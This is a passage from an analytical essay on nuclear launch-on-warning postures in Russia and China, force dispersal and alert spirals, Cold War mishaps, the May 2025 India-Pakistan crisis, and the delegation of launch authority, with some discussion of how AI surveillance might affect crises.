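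Analysts therefore disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever relied on launching before the first explosion. Blair argued that this became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as warning improved. Podvig has argued that the Soviet Union had no such posture. Their views may be closer than they sound, since missiles that can fire within three minutes suit a plan to launch either before or after the first explosion, and an outsider would see the same silos and drills in both cases.

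Moscow had good reason to doubt its other forces. American analysts in the 1970s reported that the Soviets saw their silo missiles as their "prime retaliatory force". American forces were tracking Soviet submarines, and most Russian launchers still spend peacetime in garrison. Moscow also has Perimeter, a system for getting launch orders through if the leadership is dead, because it fears decapitation. This evidence fits the thesis that doubt about survival leads states to adopt launch on warning better than the American record does, but it is circumstantial, because no public Soviet document explains the choice.

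A state that means to launch on warning must be able to detect an incoming attack, and Russia's warning system has at times had gaps. Its last Soviet-era warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and it launched the first of a new type that November. In between, it depended on ground radars, which cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. If the gap between satellite and radar detection is as long as in Blair's American timeline, losing the satellites could shorten Moscow's warning by up to half of a long-range missile's 30-minute flight. That would make a launch on warning less likely to work in time, and having fewer sensors would also make a false alarm harder to rule out.

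Russia's declared policy has moved towards acting on warning. Vladimir Putin said at the Valdai Discussion Club in October 2018 that Russia would strike back once it was certain that missiles were on their way. The doctrine he approved in November 2024, like the 2020 version, lists reliable information about a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions that may lead to nuclear use. The 2024 version extends this condition to a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border, so the warning no longer has to be of a nuclear attack.

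Another condition, also carried over from 2020, covers an attack on state or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. This is the clearest official sign of Russian doubt about survival, and it concerns the command system more than the missiles. But the doctrine only describes when the president may use nuclear weapons and does not commit him to firing before impact. Moscow also benefits if its rivals believe it would fire before impact.

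### What China has built

China kept a small nuclear force for decades and stored most of its warheads away from their missiles. Its strategists held that a state able to retaliate after an attack did not need early warning. This posture is changing quickly. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, an annual report to Congress published in December 2025, describes "attempts to achieve" an early-warning counterstrike capability and says that China probably made progress towards one in 2024.

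China's warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the attack from thousands of kilometres away. In 2024 and early 2025 China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 silos across three new fields with solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 family. In December 2024 Chinese crews fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as they would need to do to launch from many silos under attack.

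The time this would leave Chinese leaders depends mainly on where the attack comes from. The estimate below counts the alert from lift-off and assumes that Chinese crews are as fast as the American ones in Blair's timeline. Those crews launch the first silo missile about five minutes after the decision and the last about ten minutes after it.

| Flight time of the attacking missile | Alert reaches leaders | Latest decision to launch any silo missile | Latest decision to launch them all | Time to decide |
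|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | minute 4 | minute 25 | minute 20 | 16 to 21 minutes |
| 15 minutes | minute 4 | minute 10 | minute 5 | 1 to 6 minutes |

Waiting for the radars would use up part of either margin. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, has estimated that a Chinese launch-on-warning posture would allow only a couple of minutes of deliberation, which is consistent with the shorter flight time. A submarine in the western Pacific could threaten the silos that quickly, so the posture makes Beijing nervous about the same American submarines it is supposed to guard against.

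The gain is still large. An attacker would need 200 warheads, about a ninth of what the United States has deployed, to aim two at each of 100 loaded silos. In the hypothetical example, launch on warning that works only half the time would raise the average number of silo warheads that escape destruction from 5 to about 52.

Silos can also help missiles survive without any change in launch times. If China has about 300 silos and an attacker cannot tell which ones are loaded, it must use 600 warheads, two per silo, to be sure of hitting them all. That is a third of the American deployed force. The new fields are therefore weaker evidence of a decision to launch on warning than they first appear.

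Corruption may have lowered the odds that the sequence would work. The Pentagon mentions malfunctioning lids on Chinese missile silos, and since 2023 Xi Jinping has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, along with many of their subordinates. A leader who doubts his missile officers has one more reason to worry that his forces could not retaliate after an attack, but also a reason to distrust a procedure that requires those officers to act without error in ten minutes.

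### A capability is not yet a policy

Having the equipment for launch on warning does not show that a government has decided to use it that way. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has everything a rudimentary posture requires. It can detect and track an attack, some of its forces can launch at short notice, and its command system can process the warning and send out orders. But they add that the Chinese military does not appear to have adopted that posture.

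Summaries tend to lose the distinction between pursuing a capability and adopting a posture. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) describes China's "attempts to achieve" an early-warning counterstrike capability as a "posture", although it later calls this a capability that China is developing.

The biggest open question is whether the missiles in China's silos carry warheads. The Pentagon says that China has loaded missiles into the silos, but that doesn't mean they carry warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count only 34 deployed Chinese warheads (see the table of arsenals above). If both estimates are right, most of the loaded silos hold missiles without warheads. Signs that China was moving warheads from storage to the silo fields would be stronger evidence of a new policy than another satellite launch.

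Chinese military writers have wanted a launch-on-warning option for more than a decade. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, quotes the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an Academy of Military Sciences textbook. The textbook says that once China has truly established that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles, it can rapidly launch a counterattack before they explode. Between 2017 and 2020, engineers at the Rocket Force's own university published studies on measuring the performance of a launch-on-warning system. They argued that it would spare China the passive position of striking back only after being hit.

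The textbook's 2020 edition leaves out early-warning counterstrike and stresses high alertness and fast launch after an order. Cheng takes this to mean that China wants to be able to launch quickly without committing itself to fire before impact. Her reading is possible, but an omission is weak evidence, and the authors may instead have become more careful as the real system took shape. She cautions that such texts do not necessarily reflect what the leadership thinks.

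Beijing has never acknowledged adopting launch on warning, though its 2015 defence white paper mentioned improving strategic early warning to deter others from using or threatening nuclear weapons. China also maintains that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese officials disagree about whether launching on warning would break that promise. The 2013 textbook argues that it would not, because the enemy would already have fired. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, argued that it would, and called on all nuclear states to give up the practice. The promise offers little protection against a false warning, because China would then use nuclear weapons first without knowing it.

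China may be moving toward the American arrangement, in which launch on warning is an option in the war plan but officials say they do not rely on it. If so, there is no point in waiting for Beijing to announce a policy. It matters more how many silos will be on alert, how much confirmation leaders will require, and whether they can choose to wait. Cheng says these details are still unknown.

### How good is the American evidence?

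Almost everything public about China's warning system comes from the US government, which competes with China for influence and uses these reports to justify its own forces. The Pentagon qualifies its 90-second figure for the satellites with "reportedly", names no source for it, and says only that the silos are "likely" loaded. Washington has both underestimated and overestimated China's nuclear forces. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade, but by 2024 it had roughly tripled. Cheng describes four decades of American intelligence warnings that China would soon field tactical nuclear weapons, but China tested one design in 1988 and never deployed it.

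Agreement among analysts is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them worked for the US government or relied on its intelligence. Logan and Saunders did their study for a Pentagon agency. Cheng wrote at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and her evidence on radars and silo readiness comes from the Pentagon and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The existence of the silo fields is better established, because foreign scholars found them independently and published their findings.

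In September 2024 China fired an unarmed long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. The American analyst Decker Eveleth suggested that the test might have simulated an early-warning counterstrike and shown Chinese leaders that their missile force was reliable. The Pentagon thinks China was probably practising a launch it might use as a warning in a crisis, and checking that the missile worked at full range. Both explanations could be true, and nobody outside China can say which one the planners had in mind.

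### Fear, politics or momentum?

The case that doubt about survival drove China's change is reasonably strong, and it does not depend on AI. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled an American first strike on China's forces. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured, and that its deterrent rested on Washington being unsure that it could destroy every weapon. His model shows only what a careful reader could work out from public data, and is not evidence of what Xi believed. But it implies that China would gain from launching its silo missiles early.

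Chinese writers cite American missile defences and conventional precision weapons more often than any other threat. Retired general Yao Yunzhu has reported that critics of the no-first-use promise fear both, because conventional strikes could destroy part of China's nuclear force and interceptors could stop the rest. Each danger makes the other worse, since interceptors can stop a larger share of a smaller retaliation. American interceptors would stop about 18 warheads by the estimate used earlier, so a retaliation with 5 would probably fail completely, while one with 52 would get about 34 through. Launch on warning is therefore more valuable to China than it would be to a state whose rival had no missile defence.

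Tong Zhao, a Chinese expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks military threats of this kind are not the main cause. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he observes that American improvements have been gradual, and that China did not expand its forces much after Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983 or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. He adds that large silo fields are a poor answer to missile defence, and that manoeuvrable warheads or better decoys would be cheaper. Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the build-up and still cannot explain its military purpose. When foreigners discovered the silos, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills instead of blaming the United States, which would have put pressure on Washington.

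He proposes that Xi sees nuclear weapons as a way to make Washington accept China's political system and treat it as an equal. Xi has called them a strategic pillar of China's great-power status. On this view, Xi wants a larger arsenal to change how Americans think about China, whether or not it makes China's forces more likely to survive a first strike.

Zhao's argument is persuasive about the size of the build-up but weaker about the launch times. He concedes that large numbers of silos may be especially useful against a disarming strike, which is the fear at issue. Prestige explains why a leader would want 1,000 warheads by 2030, but not why he would want an alert within four minutes, because missiles on parade impress foreign governments far more than a fast data link does. The denials also have another explanation, since a state that fears for its forces has a reason not to tell its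 rival that the fear is justified. Zhao's point about gradual American progress is harder to answer, though Beijing could not have launched on warning in 1983 or 2002 because it had no warning satellites.

Momentum inside the armed forces probably matters as well. Zhao describes a military that Xi has freed from earlier limits on nuclear modernisation and protected from outside scrutiny, while civilian experts have lost influence. The Rocket Force had already been writing about early-warning counterstrike for years, and its engineers would naturally respond to a mandate to modernise by building the system they had been describing. Strategic Air Command did something similar when it added bombers and submarines to the American option. This would also explain why many Chinese nuclear experts say they cannot see the military reason for the build-up, since the officers who could explain it no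 longer have to justify it to outsiders.

Fear, ambition and momentum are hard to separate because each would lead China to make the same purchases. If China mainly fears for the survival of its forces, Washington could slow the shift by limiting the weapons that threaten them. If Xi mainly wants political recognition, limiting those weapons will achieve little unless relations also improve. If the military's own momentum is driving the shift, neither step will do much until a Chinese leader asks the military to justify its plans.

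### Does fear of AI appear in the record?

The idea that states fear AI will find their nuclear weapons is mostly an inference by Western analysts. None of the Chinese arguments for early warning that Cheng reports mentions this fear. The 2013 textbook predates the recent advances in machine learning, and the engineers' articles are about speed and deterrence. Zhao comes closest when he says that better American surveillance, especially from space, could make Chinese weapons more vulnerable, but he presents this as a possible concern and does not single out AI. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists missile defences, conventional precision weapons, strike drones and weapons in space among the dangers it faces, but not AI-assisted tracking of submarines or launchers.

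The actions of Chinese forces are somewhat more informative. The Pentagon thinks that China is probably developing jammers against radar satellites, which would help to hide its forces on the ground. China has also put automated detection and tracking on its own low-orbit satellites, so its engineers know from experience what such systems can and cannot do. Both facts are consistent with a government that takes the danger of being found seriously, but equally consistent with one preparing for a conventional war over Taiwan, in which it would want to hide its ships and conventional missiles. Fear of cyber attack on the command system is better documented in both countries, and it is a reason not to rely on launch on warning.

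AI therefore cannot have started these shifts, because the United States, Russia and China all began them before it could plausibly threaten a submarine or a launcher. It is more likely to affect how far China goes. Beijing still has to decide how many silos to keep on alert and whether to mount their warheads. A Chinese leader who came to believe that his mobile missiles could be tracked would have a strong reason to take the more dangerous course of keeping more silos on alert with their warheads mounted, and officers who have been asking for this since 2013 would be ready to agree.

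## What happens when a state disperses its forces and raises its alert level?

Before China could launch its silo missiles on warning, it would have to take most of its warheads out of storage and mount them. Other states would drive launchers into the countryside, send submarines to sea or spread bombers across more airfields. These steps can make weapons harder to destroy without reducing the time leaders have to decide. They also put nuclear weapons on roads and runways, where accidents and theft are more likely. A rival that sees these movements may think an attack is coming.

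### How a state raises readiness

A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles must first mate the two. A guarded convoy takes the warheads from the depot to the missile base, where crews lift each one onto its missile, connect it and test the connections. The time needed to fire then falls from hours or days to minutes. Emptying the depot removes a target that an enemy could have destroyed with a few weapons, but the warheads are not much safer if the missiles sit in silos or garages whose positions the enemy knows. Any lift or journey could damage a weapon. Responsibility for the warheads also passes from a few depot guards to every unit that receives one.

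Mobile launchers are much more likely to survive an attack if they leave their garrisons. In the invented force described earlier, driving them out might bring their survival rate back up from 10% to 50%. A launcher travels with vehicles that carry fuel, guards and communications equipment, hides in woods or a prepared shelter, and moves again before the enemy can find it. The crew gives up the garrison's fences and workshops, and without its buried cables they depend on radio, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the launcher. A government that disperses its launchers therefore has more reason to let field commanders decide for themselves.

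An air force can keep loaded bombers beside the runway with their crews close by, and it can spread them over 20 airfields instead of five so that an attacker must hit more bases. It can also keep some bombers in the air, out of reach of any missile aimed at a base. Dispersal takes weapons to airfields whose staff seldom handle them, and keeping armed bombers in the air exposes the weapons to flying accidents.

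Submarines are safest at sea, but a navy cannot keep its whole fleet there for long. Suppose it has four submarines, each able to patrol for 80 days, and normally keeps one at sea, one preparing to relieve it, one training and one under repair. In a crisis it keeps three at sea, tripling its warheads there. Within 80 days all three will have come home, with tired crews and overdue maintenance, and the only replacement is the submarine that was under repair. If that one isn't ready, the navy may have nothing at sea for weeks.

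Launcher and bomber crews wear out within days or weeks. A government that has dispersed all its forces therefore has a reason to force a decision in the crisis while they are ready, and its rival has a reason to wait. Ending the alert also requires crews who have slept badly for weeks to handle every weapon again.

### Mishaps on alert in the 1960s

The United States grades its readiness on a five-step scale of defence conditions, from DEFCON 5 in normal times to DEFCON 1 for imminent nuclear war. No worldwide alert has gone beyond level 3, according to Air & Space's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear “Incoming!”*, but Strategic Air Command went to level 2 during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used records of that alert to document a series of mishaps.

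On the night of 25 October a guard at a base in Minnesota saw an intruder on the fence and sounded the sabotage alarm, which set off alarms at nearby airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm for nuclear war rang by mistake. The pilots knew there were no drills at DEFCON 3, so they believed the war had started, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of mishaps draws on Sagan. Their nuclear-armed fighters were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a black bear, according to NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*. The fighters carried weapons for shooting down Soviet bombers over North America, so a take-off alone would not have started a war.

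The next day the Air Force test-launched an Atlas missile from Vandenberg in California, as already scheduled. Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes Sagan's finding that crews had been putting nuclear warheads on the missiles around it. A Soviet observer who knew that could have mistaken the test for the start of an attack. In Montana, meanwhile, the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles into service. It had too few guards to move the launch equipment and codes from separate storage, so it kept them at the silo, where one person might have been able to launch a missile.

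Sagan's most alarming case came on 27 October, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. In peacetime, the same navigation error would have caused a diplomatic protest. Sagan and Blair have both studied how one fault can set off others during a crisis, a danger that Leitenberg (1995) lists as "cascading accidents".

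All these examples come from American records. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation has "no doubt" that the Soviet side had as many mishaps, which is plausible but only an assumption.

Keeping bombers in the air proved dangerous even without a crisis. In the 1960s Strategic Air Command always had some armed bombers flying, so that a surprise attack on its bases could not destroy all its bombers. On 17 January 1966 one of them, a B-52, collided with a refuelling aircraft above Palomares in Spain. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover a third bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968 a fire forced the crew of another B-52 to bail out near Thule air base in Greenland. One man died, and the conventional explosives in its four bombs detonated when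 the aircraft hit the sea ice, contaminating the area with plutonium.

Both aircraft carried "sealed-pit" bombs, in which the nuclear material sits permanently inside a shell of high explosive. Earlier bombs kept the two apart until shortly before use. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the sealed design meant that an accident could spread deadly plutonium. It also made the bombs quicker to use, so it suited aircraft on alert.

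The United States stopped flying armed bombers on alert after the Thule crash. It officially counts 32 serious nuclear weapon accidents ("Broken Arrows") between about 1950 and 1980 and none since, according to the National Security Archive. Most of the 32 involved aircraft. Better bomb designs partly explain why it has counted none since 1980. A state that put armed bombers back in the air today would therefore probably have fewer accidents than the Americans did, if its bombs were as safe as modern American ones.

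### Why an alert looks like preparation for an attack

A government that fears an attack and a government that plans one have reasons to make the same moves.

| What a rival's sensors pick up | If the state fears an attack | If the state plans one |
|---|---|---|
| Convoys leaving warhead depots | It is emptying a vulnerable target | It is arming missiles that it means to fire |
| Launchers leaving garrison | It wants them to survive | It wants a reserve that can deter retaliation |
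| Submarines leaving port | They are safer at sea | They are moving within range of targets |
| Bombers loaded and spread out | They can escape in time | They are ready for a mission |

How much such moves should worry the rival depends on what has already happened. Suppose its analysts put the chance that the state is planning an attack at 2%, and think that a state planning one would disperse its forces 80% of the time, while a state with no such plan would do so only 5% of the time. Seeing launchers leave their garrisons would then raise their estimate to about 25%. But if the rival had dispersed its own forces the day before, a state with no plan to attack would disperse out of fear perhaps 60% of the time, and the same sighting would raise the estimate to less than 3%.

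An alert spiral can begin when a government sees images of the other side's preparations and forgets that its own actions helped provoke them. It then raises its alert level further, and the other side sees this and makes the same mistake. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list describes the same loop starting from a false alarm, with each side's precautions seeming to confirm what the other already feared. A large open dispersal is also weaker evidence of an attack than it looks, because an attacker who wanted surprise would avoid visible preparations.

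Something close to a spiral occurred in November 1983. Since 1981 the main task of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman in the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018). When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, a Soviet air army went on alert and began preparing for immediate use of its own nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, had to advise whether to respond, and he chose not to raise the alert level of American forces. He later asked what might have happened "if we had begun a precautionary generation of forces", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The CIA conceded that the consequences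 could have been serious.

Historians still disagree about how frightened Moscow was. Some documents from the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger, partly to stop NATO from stationing new missiles in Western Europe. But Soviet aircrews were preparing nuclear weapons, and an American alert would have given their commanders a real reason for fear.

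Moving weapons towards a rival is harder to explain as self-protection than hiding them at home. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) reports that expert forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.1% if Washington deploys no nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and 3.4% if it does. Some of that difference probably reflects the crises that would lead to a deployment, since the forecasters thought a deployment most likely after a Chinese takeover of Taiwan. Hu and colleagues also warn that Beijing could see a nuclear signal in flights by bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, even if Washington sent them as a conventional show of support.

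### Alerts that passed quietly

The United States put its forces on alert "almost routinely" during the crises of the 1950s and early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), and none of those alerts led to nuclear war. That record is reassuring, but even 30 alerts without nuclear war would be compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per alert, because a state facing that risk would get through all 30 about 5% of the time. In the 1950s, American nuclear forces were also so much larger than their rivals' that an opponent gained little by raising its own alert level in response.

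The alert of October 1973 is stronger evidence, because the Soviet Union by then had an arsenal comparable to America's. During the Arab-Israeli war, Moscow threatened to send troops to Egypt, and American intelligence thought a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons there, according to declassified CIA papers reported by JTA. The United States put its forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at the leadership's meetings, recalled that the alert puzzled the leaders and that they decided not to respond. The danger may have been greater at sea, where American and Soviet ships faced off that month. Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), a catalogue of Cold War alerts, ranks that face-off among the period's five most chilling episodes.

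Vladimir Putin's order of 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, produced little visible change in Russia's nuclear forces. He told his generals to put the country's deterrent forces on a "special mode of combat duty", a phrase that matches none of Russia's known alert levels, according to Good Authority's *Here's what 'high combat alert' for Russia's nuclear forces means*. The defence ministry then reported that it had strengthened the shifts at its command posts. American officials were watching Russian warhead depots, bombers, missile units and submarines, and one said that they had seen no "noticeable muscle movements" (quoted in International Business Times' *No Russian 'Muscle Movements' After Putin's Nuclear Readiness Alert, US Says*). The United States did not change its own alert level.

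Within days, Russian missile units hid their Yars launchers in the forests near Irkutsk and submarine crews began exercises in the Barents Sea, according to PIR Center's *Special Mode Of Combat Duty* (2022). Russian units often practise such moves, and Western governments did not treat them as preparation for war. The Pentagon postponed a routine Minuteman test so that nobody could misread it, which the Air Force had failed to do with a test at Vandenberg in 1962. By the end of March a Kremlin spokesman was saying that nobody was thinking about using nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Russian Tactics Fuel Uncertainty in Ukraine* (2022).

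In 1973 and in 2022, the side that did not raise its own alert level in response had large forces it expected to survive. The fact that both episodes ended quietly is therefore weak evidence of how a state that doubts its second strike would react to the same images.

### Earlier detection by AI

AI surveillance could calm a crisis by making it easier to confirm that nothing is moving, as American officials did in 2022. It could also deliver alarming news sooner. In 1983 Western analysts attributed a halt in Soviet flying to a weekend followed by a holiday, and they grew worried only when photographs showed fully armed fighters in East Germany. By then the halt had lasted a week, according to the National Security Archive. Software that compared every airfield with its normal routine might have flagged the halt on the first day. Perroots and his colleagues would then have had several more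 days to find out what was going on, but also more time to order an alert of their own.

Confirming that a state has not dispersed its launchers takes more surveillance than detecting that it has. One clear image of an empty garage is enough to show that a launcher has left, but showing that none has left means seeing every garrison, often, through cloud and darkness. A state that keeps its launchers in tunnels to protect them also hides the fact that they have not moved. Automated checks also make mistakes. Software that examined 100 sites 30 times a day and wrongly reported a departure once in 1,000 checks would produce three false reports daily. Analysts could usually dismiss each one by waiting 48 minutes for the next image, but waiting is harder for a government that doubts its second strike.

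The state being watched may also change its behaviour. If it knows that a rival will notice within an hour when its launchers drive out, and might attack the garrisons before the rest have left, it may send them out at the first sign of trouble, while the crisis is still mild. More alerts would follow, each giving the other side something to react to. AI surveillance is therefore more likely to intensify this cycle when both states doubt their forces would survive, and to calm it when the watching state feels secure. So far, this is an inference from crises in which, as far as the public record shows, people rather than software interpreted the intelligence.

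### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India launched missiles at sites in Pakistan that it linked to a terrorist attack in Kashmir. The two countries exchanged drone and missile strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May. Their nuclear threats were less open than in many earlier crises, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, and no reliable public evidence shows that either side dispersed or mated its warheads. This fits the pattern described in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood, in which the two countries make nuclear threats with words rather than by raising set alert levels.

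The clearest signal came on the last morning, when Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* (2025) called the announcement a calculated reminder of Pakistan's nuclear capability. The Stimson Center's account suggests that leaders backed away from the meeting announcement to gain time for ceasefire talks.

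On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, American officials received intelligence that alarmed them enough for Vice President JD Vance to telephone the Indian prime minister. It is still unclear what they had seen. Clary considers both preparations to fire conventional missiles and a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but he has no evidence for the second explanation. He notes that signs of changes in the stockpile brought Washington into earlier crises, and that Pakistan sometimes seems to have made such changes so that the Americans would see them. Better surveillance by a third country could then make a crisis safer, because the mediator would notice such changes sooner.

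A few hours after Vance's call, India hit the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, just over a kilometre from the offices of the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. There is almost no evidence for rumours that it also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries. She found that Pakistanis could have read the Nur Khan strike as a sign that India could decapitate their command system. Retired Indian officers denied aiming at nuclear facilities, and one was confident that nuclear war would not follow because it would hurt both sides equally.

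### Guarding weapons on the move

Pakistan keeps its warheads in central storage, where they are easier to protect from militants and disloyal insiders. The fighting in 2025 showed that India can deliver precise conventional strikes across much of Pakistan, so those few sites now look more vulnerable to attack. Dispersing the warheads would reduce that danger but create more places to guard.

Suppose 12,000 guards protect 170 warheads at six sites, or 2,000 at each. If the army put half the warheads on separate launchers and sent half the guards with them, each launcher would have about 70 guards, with only about 23 on duty at any time. A larger escort would protect a convoy better against an ambush but make it easier for satellites and drones to spot. The problem is worst for short-range weapons. Pakistan's Nasr missile flies only about 70 km, so its crews would have to take their warheads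 close to the front, where an Indian advance could overrun them.

Mistakes are also harder to contain once the weapons are moving. In 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan during peacetime, and Pakistan did not retaliate. McClafferty thinks a similar accident during the 2025 fighting could have looked like a deliberate attack. With warheads on the roads, Pakistani commanders would have had to consider whether India was hunting for the warheads.

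Pakistan's new rocket force, announced in August 2025 and modelled on China's, may reduce its need to disperse nuclear warheads. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) expects the force to leave more room for conventional fighting. If Pakistan can answer Indian strikes with conventional missiles, it has less reason to disperse nuclear ones early. But the force will also put more missile launchers on the road in a crisis, and Indian analysts will have to work out quickly which of them, if any, carry nuclear warheads.

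## When do states let others, or machines, order a launch?

A government that has sent its launchers into the countryside must decide what their crews should do if orders stop arriving. It can tell them to wait, or arrange in advance for someone else or a machine to order the launch. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made such arrangements, mainly because they feared an attack that would kill their leaders first. Pakistan may have done so too.

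### Authority, ability and automatic release

Legal authority is the right to order a launch. Physical ability means having a mated weapon, a working launcher, enough people to operate it and any codes that unlock it. Under automatic release, a machine starts the launch when its sensors detect certain conditions, and nobody has to decide at that moment.

A commander may have only the authority to launch, or only the ability. A general with permission to retaliate can't do so if only the president had the codes and the president is dead, which could mean no retaliation. A submarine crew may be able to fire without permission, which makes an unauthorised launch possible. Until 1997, American missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from ashore. Automatic release removes the risk of disobedience, but a machine responds to a faulty sensor just as it would to an attack, which raises the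 risk of an accidental launch.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* made the first documentary proof public in 1998.

Part of this authority covered the defence of American territory. Soviet bombers might be overhead before anyone could consult the president, so presidents were willing to allow almost automatic nuclear use against them. Eisenhower soon supported broader instructions for attacks in which commanders had no time or no means to consult him. According to the National Security Archive, the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could respond on their own if the Soviet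 Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president.

A 1957 draft of U.S. instructions for using nuclear weapons, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets out what Strategic Air Command should do if a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred" and it could not reach the Joint Chiefs. A radar warning alone would not have met that condition. Censors removed the lines that followed, so the public still doesn't know how much the command could then have fired.

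The Atlantic commander also had to warn his aircrews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. That safeguard disappeared as missiles replaced bombers.

Delegation makes mistakes more likely even if every officer is loyal. Suppose ten commanders hold this authority, and in a severe crisis each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack has begun and the president is dead. The chance that at least one does is about 1%. By the break-even rule, delegation makes the country safer only if it cuts the chance of a real attack in that crisis by more than one percentage point.

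Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept Eisenhower's instructions, but in October 1968 Johnson narrowed them. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Under the new orders, commanders could limit their response to the country responsible, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Meanwhile, coded locks reduced what officers could do without their superiors' help.

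It is unclear when pre-delegation ended. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances. In 1998, unnamed sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* claimed that some elements of the practice remained. Two decades later, Acton thought it had stopped.

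### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The crews lock the letters in a safe and destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

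If the prime minister's letter leaves the decision to the submarine captain, that is pre-delegation. If it orders retaliation, the prime minister has already decided, and the captain only has to establish that the government is gone. In both cases the letter gives the captain only authority, because British crews can already launch without a code from ashore. A captain and several crew members acting together could therefore fire without an order. Britain relies on their discipline, and on the need for several people to take part, to prevent this.

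This answer to decapitation is much less dangerous than one that works in minutes, because a captain whose submarine nobody can find has days or weeks to listen for radio stations and naval signals before opening the safe that holds the letter. A long communications failure could still mislead the crew, but they would have time to notice that Britain was still broadcasting. They would lose that time if a rival learned to track the submarine, and a captain who thought an attack submarine was close behind might feel he had to open the letter early.

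### Pakistan's field weapons

Analysts have long suspected that Pakistan would delegate authority to launch its short-range nuclear missiles in a war with India. The political scientist Vipin Narang has argued that a threat to use nuclear weapons early on the battlefield is hard to carry out unless commanders near the front can fire them. Indian forces might overrun the crews of Pakistan's short-range Nasr missiles, or jam their communications, before permission to fire arrived. Pakistani officials reply that the National Command Authority keeps control of every nuclear weapon.

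When a state stores its warheads centrally, delegating launch authority is almost meaningless in peacetime, because field crews have no warheads to fire. No public evidence settles how much control over launch a government would keep once convoys had delivered the warheads. It could issue them and hold back the codes, or issue both and forbid their use without an order, and outsiders would not see the difference.

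India's strike near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners in May 2025 gave Islamabad a new reason to fear decapitation. That fear is a reason to delegate launch authority over long-range weapons as well, while the fear of losing the short-range Nasr missile to advancing troops is a reason to delegate only at the front. Delegation at the front is more dangerous, because a junior officer under attack would know the least about the wider war and have the strongest reason to fire.

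### Perimeter, step by step

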